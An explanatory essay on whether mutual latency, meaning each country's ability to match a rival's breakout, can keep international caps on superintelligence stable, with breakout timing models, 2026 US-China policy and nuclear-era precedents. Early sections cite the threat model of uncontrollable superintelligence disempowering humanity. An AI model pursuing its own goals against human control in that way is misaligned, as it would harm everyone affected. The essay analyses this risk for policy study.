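# Mutual latency as a way to keep multilateral caps on AI stable

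## Caps on advanced AI and the case for a single developer

Mutual latency is one proposed way to stabilize an international cap, or agreed limit, on AI development. Most people who propose a cap want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. The usual objection is that any country could break the agreement and build superintelligence before the others caught up, so the race will end only when a single developer has it.

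### What a cap would limit

Every cap is meant to keep all the parties below some threshold of capability. The obvious threshold is superintelligence. Some people would set it lower, at AI that can do AI research by itself, because such a system might reach superintelligence without much human help.

Capability limits are awkward to write into a treaty because inspectors can test a model only once it exists, and by then it may be too late. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the American lawmakers Sanders and Casar, nonetheless bases its ban on capability. It would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

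The alternative is to limit what goes into an AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group. Its main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The ceiling is lower than the training compute of some models that companies had already released when the draft appeared, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

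To enforce this, the parties would have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how they are used. That looks feasible mostly because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Without that ban, the compute limit would become looser every year as algorithms improved, and a model at the 10^24 ceiling in a few years could be much more capable than one at the same ceiling today. The research ban is also the hardest part to check, because it relies on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers, which seem to provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips.

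The main reason for these measures is the fear of losing control of advanced AI. An AI's behaviour emerges from training instead of being written line by line, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can yet adjust a model to give it a particular goal. They think a superintelligence built this way could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly drive it extinct. Experts disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey that their paper cites, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance unacceptable, given that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

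A government could want a cap without believing much of this, because a halt would also delay mass unemployment, the misuse of powerful models, and the kind of sudden advance that tempts a rival to strike first. Proponents of the agreement acknowledge that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, and risking leaks of secrets through the inspections.

### Latency and breakout

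A country that signs a cap on AI keeps its chips, its engineers, the models it has already trained and its knowledge of how to build more. Latency means being able to cross the cap's threshold within a known, fairly short time but not having done so. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it describes states that could build a bomb quickly but have not.

Defection means breaking the cap, openly or in secret. A breakout is a defection that aims to cross the threshold. Not every defection is a breakout. For example, a company that secretly trains a model at five times the compute limit to get a better coding assistant has defected, but it is still far from superintelligence. Breakout time is how long a party needs to get from the permitted level to the threshold.

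In a hypothetical case, two countries agree to train nothing above 10^24 operations, and the threshold lies at 10^27. (Nobody knows where it lies, and it would drop as algorithms improved.) Country A has data centres that can sustain 10^20 operations a second, all of them busy running permitted models. To break out, A would need perhaps a month to clear the machines and prepare. The training run would then take 10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, so A's breakout time is roughly five months. If A doubles its stock of chips for legal purposes, the run takes 58 days and the breakout time falls to about three months. The agreement has become easier to break even though A has complied with it.

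How much latency a cap leaves depends on its wording. Sanders and Casar's definition would ban even a model that is one easy modification short of the threshold, so a party could presumably stay latent only through its hardware and know-how. A limit on compute alone would leave it much more latency.

### The case for a single developer

If AI systems take over AI research, Scher and colleagues expect a feedback loop that could produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. They favour a cap, but a sceptic could use their figures against it. They estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

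A short sprint matters more when the prize is large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the prize is enormous, with economic and military predominance at stake, and that a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reprints the passage. On arms control near superintelligence, Aschenbrenner writes that "'breakout' is too easy", because of the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on the same incentive.

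The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who reaches a similar conclusion by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can own a bomb for decades without using it, and its rivals' bombs give it a good reason not to. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the advocates of a cap believe, Ash argues, then "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that has kept its promise not to build superintelligence cannot retaliate, and it cannot start building once the other side has won.

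A country could also hide a breakout in data centres that do a great deal of ordinary work. Governments have missed large programmes before, as when Western intelligence services failed to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 80s. If a country cannot be sure of catching a cheat in time, and being second is ruinous, it has to assume that its rivals have the same worry about it. Its safest move is then to break out first, even if no country is reckless or greedy.

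The philosophy teacher tests how far the logic holds with a simple game. Two sides each choose to build superintelligence or to pause. If neither builds, both get 0. Winning the race with a system that stays under control is worth W, and losing to the other side's system costs W. There is a probability p that the winner loses control, which costs both sides D. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses from winning cancel out. The payoffs for one side are then:

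| | The other side pauses | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| Build | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

If the other side builds, building is better than pausing for any p below 1. If the other side pauses, building is better only when (1 − p)W > pD, or p < W / (W + D). Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side builds regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. Above it the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual building and mutual pausing are both stable, and each side will pause if it is confident that the other will.

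Ash says deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that is about right only if losing control is no worse than winning is good. If losing control is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the danger at 10% or more. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that real leaders might value winning far more than this assumes. For example, someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry.

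This answers only half of Aschenbrenner's point. A high enough risk of doom removes the incentive to build while the other side pauses, but a country that fears its rival is building will still build, and the essay concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. The game's result also depends heavily on the assumptions that the first superintelligence defeats any that arrives later and that neither side can see what the other is doing and respond.

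People who find the argument convincing want one project to hold the technology, but they disagree about whose. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that the US should develop it first, with a healthy lead. Scher and colleagues classify that essay, and one by Amodei, as proposals to race ahead while slowing opponents. Others want the single developer to be international. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023 a multinational consortium with sole permission to develop advanced AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued in 2024 for a joint global project. They say they worry more about the danger of racing than the ease of breakout, but they too want one project working at the frontier instead of several rivals.

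A single developer would be exempt from the cap, but the cap would still apply to everyone else, so somebody would still have to find any secret data centres.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have agreed to a cap or formally proposed one to its rivals. The proposals have come from legislators and campaigners. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the US and the UK. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) dates the US bill, from Sanders and Casar, to 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. It would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence everywhere.

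In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government declined to back the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

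Any serious cap would need both the US and China. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives much the same account from the Chinese side. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War red telephone, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using it or what each side would tell the other. The September summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety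 channel* (2026).

The September outcome does not limit what either country may build. Donald Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, but it included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

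Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which restricts military use of AI but not its development. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So US policy in late 2026 looks much closer to racing ahead while slowing opponents than to any kind of cap. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

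The reply to the single-developer argument is that a short breakout time helps the other parties respond to a defection as well as helping the defector. If every party to a cap can cross the threshold soon after any other, a defector gains only a brief lead and sets off the race that the cap was preventing. On this view, the shared ability, called mutual latency, deters each party from breaking out, so a cap can last with several capable developers under it.

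## The mutual latency argument, premise by premise

The argument that mutual latency can hold a cap together has five premises:

1. If a party defects, the other parties find out in time to respond.
2. They are then able to start a matching breakout, meaning a breakout of their own in answer to the defector's.
3. A matching breakout denies the defector a decisive advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it disarm the others or impose its will on them.
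4. Every party prefers the cap to a matched race, even one in which it has the head start that comes from defecting first.
5. The others would in fact match.

If all five are true, no party gains by defecting from a cap that the others are keeping.

The parties also have to believe the premises. A government that wrongly thinks its rival has let its chips and expertise decay may break out even though the rival could match it within weeks. Mutual latency therefore requires every party to be latent and to know that the others are.

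In *Part III* of a report series on tamper-resistant hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) come closest to stating this argument for AI. They compare two kinds of agreement between rival blocs. Under the first, the chips can prove to outsiders what work they have done but will run anything, so a country can leave whenever it likes. Under the second, the chips are locked so that they can't run forbidden work. Although the first agreement looks flimsier, it shrinks the gain from leaving first, because the other country can also leave as soon as it notices. With locked chips, a country that had secretly learned to unlock its own could build a lead while its rival was still working out how to do the same.

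### A four-month head start

Suppose two equally capable countries are each 12 months from the threshold. One defects in secret. The other detects this after three months and needs one more month to restart its own programme. The defector crosses the threshold in month 12 and the other country in month 16.

The head start is four months, the detection delay plus the restart delay, whatever the breakout time. If the detection delay is D, the restart delay is R and both countries have breakout time T, the defector finishes at T and the other country at D + R + T, which is D + R later.

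Breakout time determines how far the second country gets before the defector finishes. In this example, it has done eight months of work by then and is two thirds of the way there. During those eight months, both countries are openly racing and could still agree to stop. With a breakout time of only three months, the defector finishes in month 3, just as the second country finds out. The second country restarts in month 4 and finishes in month 7. The head start is still four months, but the second country has to begin its programme a month after its rival has built superintelligence, and the rival may well be able to stop it. For the second country to restart before the defector finishes, T has to be greater than D + R.

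Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar condition for countries that start out unequal. If a leader pauses and a follower secretly advances, the leader stays ahead only if it restarts before the follower catches up. If the countries start out equal, the defector is ahead from the first day, so Gan asks how long a lead must be to be decisive. Nobody knows, but the four-month head start would be tolerable if the answer is six months and would let the defector win if it is three.

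These examples assume steady progress, which is probably wrong, because better AI speeds up AI research. *AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, predicts that the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. Progress also accelerates in Gan's model, whose capability scale runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the whole scale takes 18 months to cover, but the second half takes only about three months.

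The last row of this table compresses Gan's curve into 12 months and keeps the same delays. Progress is the share of the distance from the permitted level to the threshold that has been covered.

| Breakout | Defector's progress when the other country restarts | Other country's progress when the defector finishes | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, steady | 33% | 67% | 4 months |
| 3 months, steady | 100% | 0% | 4 months |
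| 12 months, accelerating | 10% | 29% | 4 months |

If progress accelerates, the defector has gained little by the time the other country restarts. But when the defector finishes, the second country is much further behind, because it still has the last four months of the curve to go, when most of the progress happens. It would do a little better if it had added chips during the delay. Acceleration also makes it risky to set a cap close to the threshold. A cap halfway up Gan's scale would leave about three months of breakout time instead of 18.

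The breakout could be much shorter than three months. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Under it, the US and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep building data centres. This would create a compute overhang, meaning computing capacity that builds up under a cap and could be used at once if the cap ended. Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes the run-up to superintelligence about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks. By 2040, after another 100-fold increase, it could take a single day. A country that needed four months to detect a defection and restart would be far too late in either case.

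### What happens if a premise is false

A defector that can hide its programme until it finishes faces no race. In the 12-month example, the other country would find out in month 12, restart in month 13 and finish in month 25, giving the defector a 13-month lead. Each day saved in detecting the programme or restarting shortens that lead by a day. Keeping a team on standby so that work could restart in a week instead of a month would help about as much as detecting the violation three weeks sooner.

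Detecting a defection is not much use to a country that cannot match it, for example because it scrapped its chips when it joined the cap. A country that can match but needs 24 months instead of 12 finishes in month 28, 16 months after the defector. Hunter Ash objects in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that retaliation would come too late. That fits the three-month example, but in the 12-month example the second country has eight months to respond before the defector finishes.

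Matching also fails if a short lead is enough to win. Aarne and Petrie accept that an agreement without locks would be unstable if a country could gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, before the others reacted. They assume that verification works in nearly real time, so the country would have to do this within perhaps hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025. Slower detection would make it much easier by giving the defector months. Forethought worries that a single secret project under Plan A could have superintelligence within a week and a decisive advantage soon afterwards. Fear that another country might try this would then tempt each country to go first.

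Some governments might want a race. They could believe that superintelligence is safe, that they would win even without the advantage of surprise, or that the cap locks them into second place. The threat of a matched race would not deter such governments. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that every state in a winner-takes-all contest will race even if catastrophe is likely, because the alternative is guaranteed defeat. But not racing leads to defeat only if a rival builds superintelligence, and if the cap holds, nobody does. So the Lowy argument applies best to a government that already expects its rival to defect and get away with it, and whether that expectation is reasonable depends mostly on detection and matching.

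Even a country that can match a rival's defection might decide not to, in which case the deterrent is a bluff. Aarne and Petrie's model excludes this possibility by assuming that a detected defection always leads to an unrestricted race. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement with military force. That is less reassuring about matching, because a government that accepted a cap out of fear of superintelligence would have to respond to its rival's project by starting its own. The more it feared the technology, the less it would want to do so.

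Forethought's criticism of Plan A gives some reason for optimism here. Under Plan A, if one side breaks the deal, the other is supposed to destroy the defector's data centres, and would lose its own in the process. Forethought doubts that a government would accept such enormous and immediate economic costs when it could keep its data centres and race instead. This suggests that a threat to match a breakout is more credible than a threat of mutual destruction of data centres. Whether governments could fear a matched race enough to keep the cap, and still be willing to join one, depends on their payoffs.

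### Strong and weak versions

In the strong version of the argument, latency alone would keep a cap stable, without sanctions, inspectors or threats of force. Everyone would be deterred from breaking the cap by the prospect of rivals racing to match them. In the weak version, latency helps stabilize a cap that also has verification and sanctions.

The strong version cannot be literally right, because being able to build superintelligence does not help a country notice that someone else is building it. A more defensible version is that matching is the only penalty a cap needs, and that each country's own intelligence services can do the detecting. Even this version requires that the other countries detect a defection in time, that they can match it, that they choose to, and that matching denies the defector a decisive advantage. If each of these has a 90% chance and they are independent, the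 chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66%. A government that cared enough about winning might defect on the roughly one-in-three chance that at least one fails.

Those odds are enough for the weak version of the argument. A two-thirds chance of gaining only a brief lead makes a breakout much less attractive, and sanctions can make it less attractive still. Verification shortens the time it takes to detect a breakout, and latency gives each country a response it can carry out without waiting for its allies to agree.

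Even on the weak version, though, adding latency could weaken a cap that inspectors already verify well. In the earlier example of a country with a five-month breakout time, doubling its chips cut that time to about three months. The extra chips would let the country match a rival faster, but they would also give the rival's inspectors less time to catch a breakout.

Neither version guarantees that a cap will last. In Gan's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when mutual restraint is one too. If each country expects the other to break out, both will, and latency just lets them start sooner.

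### Sanctions, sabotage, locks and hedging

Sanctions punish a defector in another area, such as trade, without reducing its lead. A country that endures them for a year could still become the only one with superintelligence, and might not care about them after that. A matching breakout targets the lead directly. Sanctions are much better suited to small violations, though. If a company secretly trains an oversized coding assistant, restricting its chip supplies is reasonable, while starting a race to superintelligence would be out of proportion.

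A threat of sabotage, such as a cyberattack, is meant to stop the defector's project so that nobody crosses the threshold, whereas a successful matching breakout means that two countries cross it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage could slow progress but probably could not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and distributed training would eventually make big data centres unnecessary. Not needing big data centres would help a country trying to match a defector, but it would also help the defector hide.

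Hardware locks prevent forbidden work instead of punishing it. They can slow a breakout, giving other countries more time to notice, but they also slow any country that wants to respond. If the second country in the 12-month example needed five months to unlock its chips, instead of one month to restart, the defector's head start would be eight months.

A state hedges when it keeps the ability to build something quickly in case its rivals build it first. Hedging needs no agreement and can be kept secret, whereas mutual latency deters only if everyone knows about it. Hedging by one state alone could even be worse than no latency at all, because if only one party to a cap can cross the threshold quickly, it can defect without worrying that anyone will match it.

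### Who has argued this for AI

Most published statements of the argument are partial or implicit. Aarne and Petrie's is the fullest, but it concerns agreements on AI safety norms in general, not only caps, and they model just two blocs. They defend the weak version. Their agreement depends on hardware that can verify compliance, and they expect retaliation to include measures besides abandoning the rules. In their model, quick detection keeps the first defector's chance of winning the race close to 50%. They also acknowledge that the agreement could collapse suddenly into a very fast race, because the countries still have large numbers of unrestricted chips.

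Gan models the threat to restart development more formally, in combination with monitoring that both countries pay for. Gan derives the conditions under which a country would carry out the threat, whereas Aarne and Petrie assume that it would. But the model covers a single round of decisions, and Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a negotiated slowdown that would preserve "mutual visibility and the ability to respond to defection". Each side could then detect defection and respond to it, though not necessarily with a matching breakout. The post's precedent is the START treaties, in which the US and the Soviet Union (later Russia) accepted limits and reductions in stages.

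One of Plan A's principles comes close to mutual latency. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that companies in several countries should reach comparable capability, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, adds that if companies had to publish their algorithms, competitors could quickly copy any advance, which would make advances less profitable.

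However, the plan does not rely on rivals matching a defector. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the data centres built under it and fall back on agreed reserves of compute, in roughly their pre-deal proportions. One of Plan A's co-authors estimates that such a slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The post gives a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on track to. So even people who want several countries to stay at the frontier do not think comparable capability is enough to hold a deal together.

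The argument is much older in nuclear policy, where the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed in the 1980s that countries could abolish their nuclear weapons and rely on their ability to rebuild them for deterrence.

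## Nuclear plans to deter with production capacity instead of weapons

Schell was reviving an old idea. American officials worked out a version of it early in 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs and they knew its monopoly would not last long.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US government set up a committee to study how the world might control atomic energy. Acheson (1946), the State Department official who chaired it, sent its conclusions to the Secretary of State in March. The consultants who drafted *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, led by David Lilienthal, thought that a treaty outlawing the bomb would give little security, even with international inspectors. They wanted an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to control the raw materials, run the production plants and do all research on explosives, which would in effect have made it a single developer.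 Countries would keep the safer work, such as running low-risk power reactors, under licence.

The international authority's plants had to stand on some country's soil, and a token UN guard could not stop that country's army from taking them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize the plants on theirs. The earliest version of mutual latency was thus a safeguard in case a single developer lost control of its facilities. People who now present mutual latency and a single developer as alternatives could combine them in the same way.

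The timing in this plan looks favourable. Seizing a plant is an open act, so the detection delay would be close to zero. The consultants thought a country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. If the others took three months to convert their own plants to weapons work, the defector's head start would be three months, and the others would begin at least nine months before the defector had enough weapons. To keep a defector from making weapons sooner, the consultants also wanted stockpiles to be small and, where possible, denatured (made unsuitable for bombs).

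The transition was a weaker point, because the balance would exist only at the end. The consultants expected other countries to catch up with the US within five to twenty years whatever happened. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* told American readers that the existing plants would stay in the US in the meantime, so a breakdown would leave the country in a favourable position. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch amended its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the amended plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

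### What Kahn, Schell and Mazarr wanted states to keep ready

Ford (2010), *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea of deterring with production capacity from there. Christopher Ford had been the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation and had defended a modest version of the idea for the government in 2007.

In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn argued that a "mobilization base" would be especially valuable under an arms control agreement. He meant the factories, designs and plans with which a country could expand its forces quickly. A Soviet leader thinking of cheating would have to expect an accelerated arms race in reply, and Kahn thought a good enough base would make that penalty very credible. He was willing to accept worse weapons to get such a base. For example, the best M-60 tank turret was cast in one piece, but only a few foundries could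 do that. A turret in several pieces would perform a little worse, but many more factories could make the parts.

Kahn's base was meant to back up an arms limit that left plenty of weapons in service. He thought a world with no nuclear weapons would be hopelessly unstable, because the effect of cheating depends on how many weapons everyone else has. Ten hidden warheads would make little difference against a rival with a thousand, but they would give the cheater a monopoly if no one else had any.

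Earlier plans for abolishing nuclear weapons had seemed to need a world government, which nobody wanted to found. In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell argued that deterrence could take the place of a world government, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the bomb. If a country suddenly rearmed, the countries it threatened would rearm too, and the world would return to something like the Cold War balance. He called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". It depended on more than knowledge, so his treaty would permit considerable preparations for making nuclear weapons and hold the main powers at a defined state of readiness. He also suggested that countries keep large, tested defences, so that a small force built in secret would have trouble getting through.

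Other proposals kept states closer to having usable weapons. A 1993 RAND study for the US Air Force imagined the major powers keeping a few weapons and the capacity to make many more. Two of its authors set a target of hundreds of weapons, perhaps one or two thousand, within months. In 1997 Michael Mazarr edited a volume on "virtual nuclear arsenals", under which states would take their weapons apart but keep the pieces, so that they could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. O'Hanlon (2010), in *Thinking About Global Zero*, thought that such arrangements left nuclear weapons too central to military planning. He would keep robust plans for rearming, a team that the government could call back together and some dormant laboratories, but no stocks of fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs) ready for use.

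| Plan | What states keep | Time to rearm |
|---|---|---|
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* | Internationally owned plants on several countries' soil | A year or more, for militarily useful numbers |
| Schell | Regulated preparations for manufacture, and defences | Set by the treaty |
| RAND study | Production capacity and a few finished weapons | Months, for hundreds or more |
| Mazarr | Dismantled weapons | Days or weeks, for a few dozen |
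| O’Hanlon | Plans, experts and dormant facilities | Months, for a modest number |

The shorter times in this table have the same drawback as a short breakout time for AI. Suppose every country can reassemble its weapons in two weeks. If a government takes one week to detect a rival's breakout and two more to decide what to do, the rival will finish reassembling its weapons a week before the government starts. The rival will then have weapons for three weeks while the government has none. Whether that matters depends on what the rival can do in that time.

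### Schelling's objection

Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, first wrote about deterrence under total disarmament in 1962. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he thought production capacity could do a great deal to deter. He complained that the new advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons had not asked what would happen in a world without them if a major war broke out.

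Schelling began with what it means to "have the bomb". India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, supposedly for peaceful purposes, and two years later he argued that it hardly mattered whether India kept a finished weapon in stock. He thought it more useful to describe a country's capability as a schedule of how many weapons, of what size, it could produce by what date. On this view, disarmament lengthens the time a country needs to build weapons but can never remove its ability to build them. The US needed about five years to build its first two bombs, whereas India in 2009 might have needed a few weeks. Cheating would shorten the schedule further. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of Schelling's refrigerator, and he thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could make a government doubt that it had hidden the plutonium successfully. He therefore expected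 responsible governments to hide some and to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

If war looks likely, each government has to expect its rivals to start rearming as soon as the fighting begins, if not before, so each rushes to rearm first. Schelling thought the winner of this race might use its first weapons on the enemy's rearmament facilities and demand surrender while it went on building more. It might instead threaten such a strike unless the enemy let in inspectors to find and dismantle everything, or it might attack the enemy's leadership. A government doing any of these would see it as self-defence. Schelling did allow that the two sides might instead agree to rearm together, each building a small deterrent under the existing inspections, but he did not sound hopeful about it.

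In Schelling's story, the first country to finish uses its lead to strike the second before it can finish too. If the strike works, a lead of three weeks is as decisive as a lead of three years. This undermines the premise that a matching breakout denies the defector a decisive advantage, even when the second country would otherwise finish only a few weeks or months late.

A race to rearm does not have to start with cheating, either. Two governments could sincerely keep a treaty for decades and then rearm because of a quarrel over territory. The prospect of a matched race might have deterred them in peacetime, but a country that is losing a war has much less to fear from ending the treaty. Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), describes a similar trap in 1914, when railways and army reserves formed a mobilization machine that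 was hard and dangerous to stop. Germany thought it had to win quickly, before Russia's larger army was ready.

Schelling predicted that perhaps a dozen countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" in peacetime, along with drills and lists of targets for destroying everyone else's facilities. He preferred the existing nuclear balance. The US had taken a couple of decades to learn how to protect its forces well enough that nobody could gain by striking first, and he did not want to give that up for a world where countries again felt an urge to pre-empt.

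Kahn had seen the same danger in 1960. A country that got ahead in a rearmament race might feel it was doing the world a favour by attacking its opponent before the balance of terror returned. In Mazarr's volume, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz objected more fundamentally that only finished weapons deter: "Factory deterrence is deterrence one step removed." He thought countries would worry incessantly about rearming more slowly than their rivals. He also thought virtual arsenals would be useless for protecting allies, because an aggressor could seize a city before anyone had rearmed, then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to get it back.

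Schelling cited Charles Glaser's 2008 essay *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* as one of the few works that openly questioned the goal of zero nuclear weapons. Small arsenals are a problem because each extra weapon matters more, as in Kahn's argument about hidden warheads, and because they are easier to destroy.

A force that does not exist yet may be even easier to stop. Ford compares a missile on a patrolling submarine, which an enemy can stop only by finding the submarine or the missile, with a disassembled warhead meant for a submarine in port. To use the warhead, its owner has to reassemble it, get the missile working, put the two together, load the submarine, keep the port open and get the submarine out to sea. An enemy needs to block only one of these six steps. If each step independently had a 90% chance of surviving an attack, all six would survive only 53% of the time.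 Good verification makes the enemy's job easier, because inspectors need to know where everything is. Mazarr conceded that verification and survivability trade off fairly directly, and that the tradeoff may be impossible to resolve.

### Replies to Schelling

Bollfrass (2009), a researcher at the Stimson Center, published the most direct reply within months. *Freezer Burn, Part II* argued that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs can do, because they are good at destroying cities and that does not win wars. General Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured the Confederate capital, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. If the first country to rearm gains little, the urge to pre-empt is much weaker.

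The obvious counterexample is Japan in 1945. To answer it, Bollfrass relied on Ward Wilson's reinterpretation of how that war ended, which many historians would dispute. Even if Wilson is right, the winner of the rearmament race Schelling described could aim at laboratories and reactors instead of cities, and a few bombs could destroy those.

Bollfrass also argued that the great powers would never have disarmed unless they had already accepted that nuclear weapons are of limited use, built a strong system of conventional enforcement and settled the main disputes between the US and Russia. That seems right as a prediction, but it removes the appeal of Schell's proposal, which was meant to let countries abolish nuclear weapons while they still distrusted each other. If the proposal works only after they have stopped being dangerous rivals, the capacity to rearm contributes little to deterrence.

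Mazarr doubted that any state would adopt a doctrine of launching its weapons as it reassembled them. Ford found no basis for this confidence, and a government at war might well ignore its doctrine. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that a race to reassemble weapons would become more stable once a few were back on alert. As Ford noted, this implies that finished weapons are more stabilising than potential ones, as Schelling thought.

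The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz offered a more practical answer to the survivability problem. They proposed burying the rearmament facilities in deep tunnels and spreading them out. This would help, but a country would still have to connect the tunnels to each other and to its missiles, and the system would probably be expensive. The expense might limit it to a few rich countries, though that would be simpler than having forty countries take part.

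O'Hanlon dealt with a different weakness, the uncertainty about when a country may rearm. He wanted the treaty to specify the grounds, which would be a direct violation by another party or, more controversially, another country's development of an especially lethal engineered pathogen. A government that suspected a violation could take its intelligence to the UN Security Council before the rival had finished a bomb. If the Council was unpersuaded, the US would reserve the right to rearm anyway in self-defence.

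Rules like these could cut weeks of argument from the restart delay, but they might also give a nervous government permission to rearm first. O'Hanlon thought strong suspicion might be enough to justify rearming, even without hard evidence. If both sides have strong suspicions in a crisis, both could legally rearm, and each would take the other's rearming as confirmation of its fears.

Governments might also fail to respond to violations. David Kay, a former weapons inspector writing in Mazarr's volume, worried that they would try hard not to find any, because finding one would oblige them to do something terrible. He mentioned the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. Another contributor, Peter Wilson, doubted that a US president would restart weapons production for anything short of an extraordinary threat if doing so might set off rearmament all over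 the world. Rearming too readily, as Schelling described, or hardly at all would be bad for a treaty that depends on measured retaliation, and it is difficult to predict which a given government will do.

### Ford's assessment

Ford came to doubt that countries could rely on rearmament capacity in a world without nuclear weapons. He expected them to compete over how fast they could rearm instead of over weapons, with each redesigning its warheads for faster assembly. A treaty could not easily equalise these speeds, because they depend so much on secret designs, budgets and even environmental law. Countries would need drills to stay in practice, but the drills would look like actual rearmament. He also thought the arrangement might be a Catch-22, because states that trusted each other enough to accept it might no longer need it. Still, he wanted people to compare it with the realistic alternatives,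 since any industrial country will have some capacity to build a bomb regardless of the treaty.

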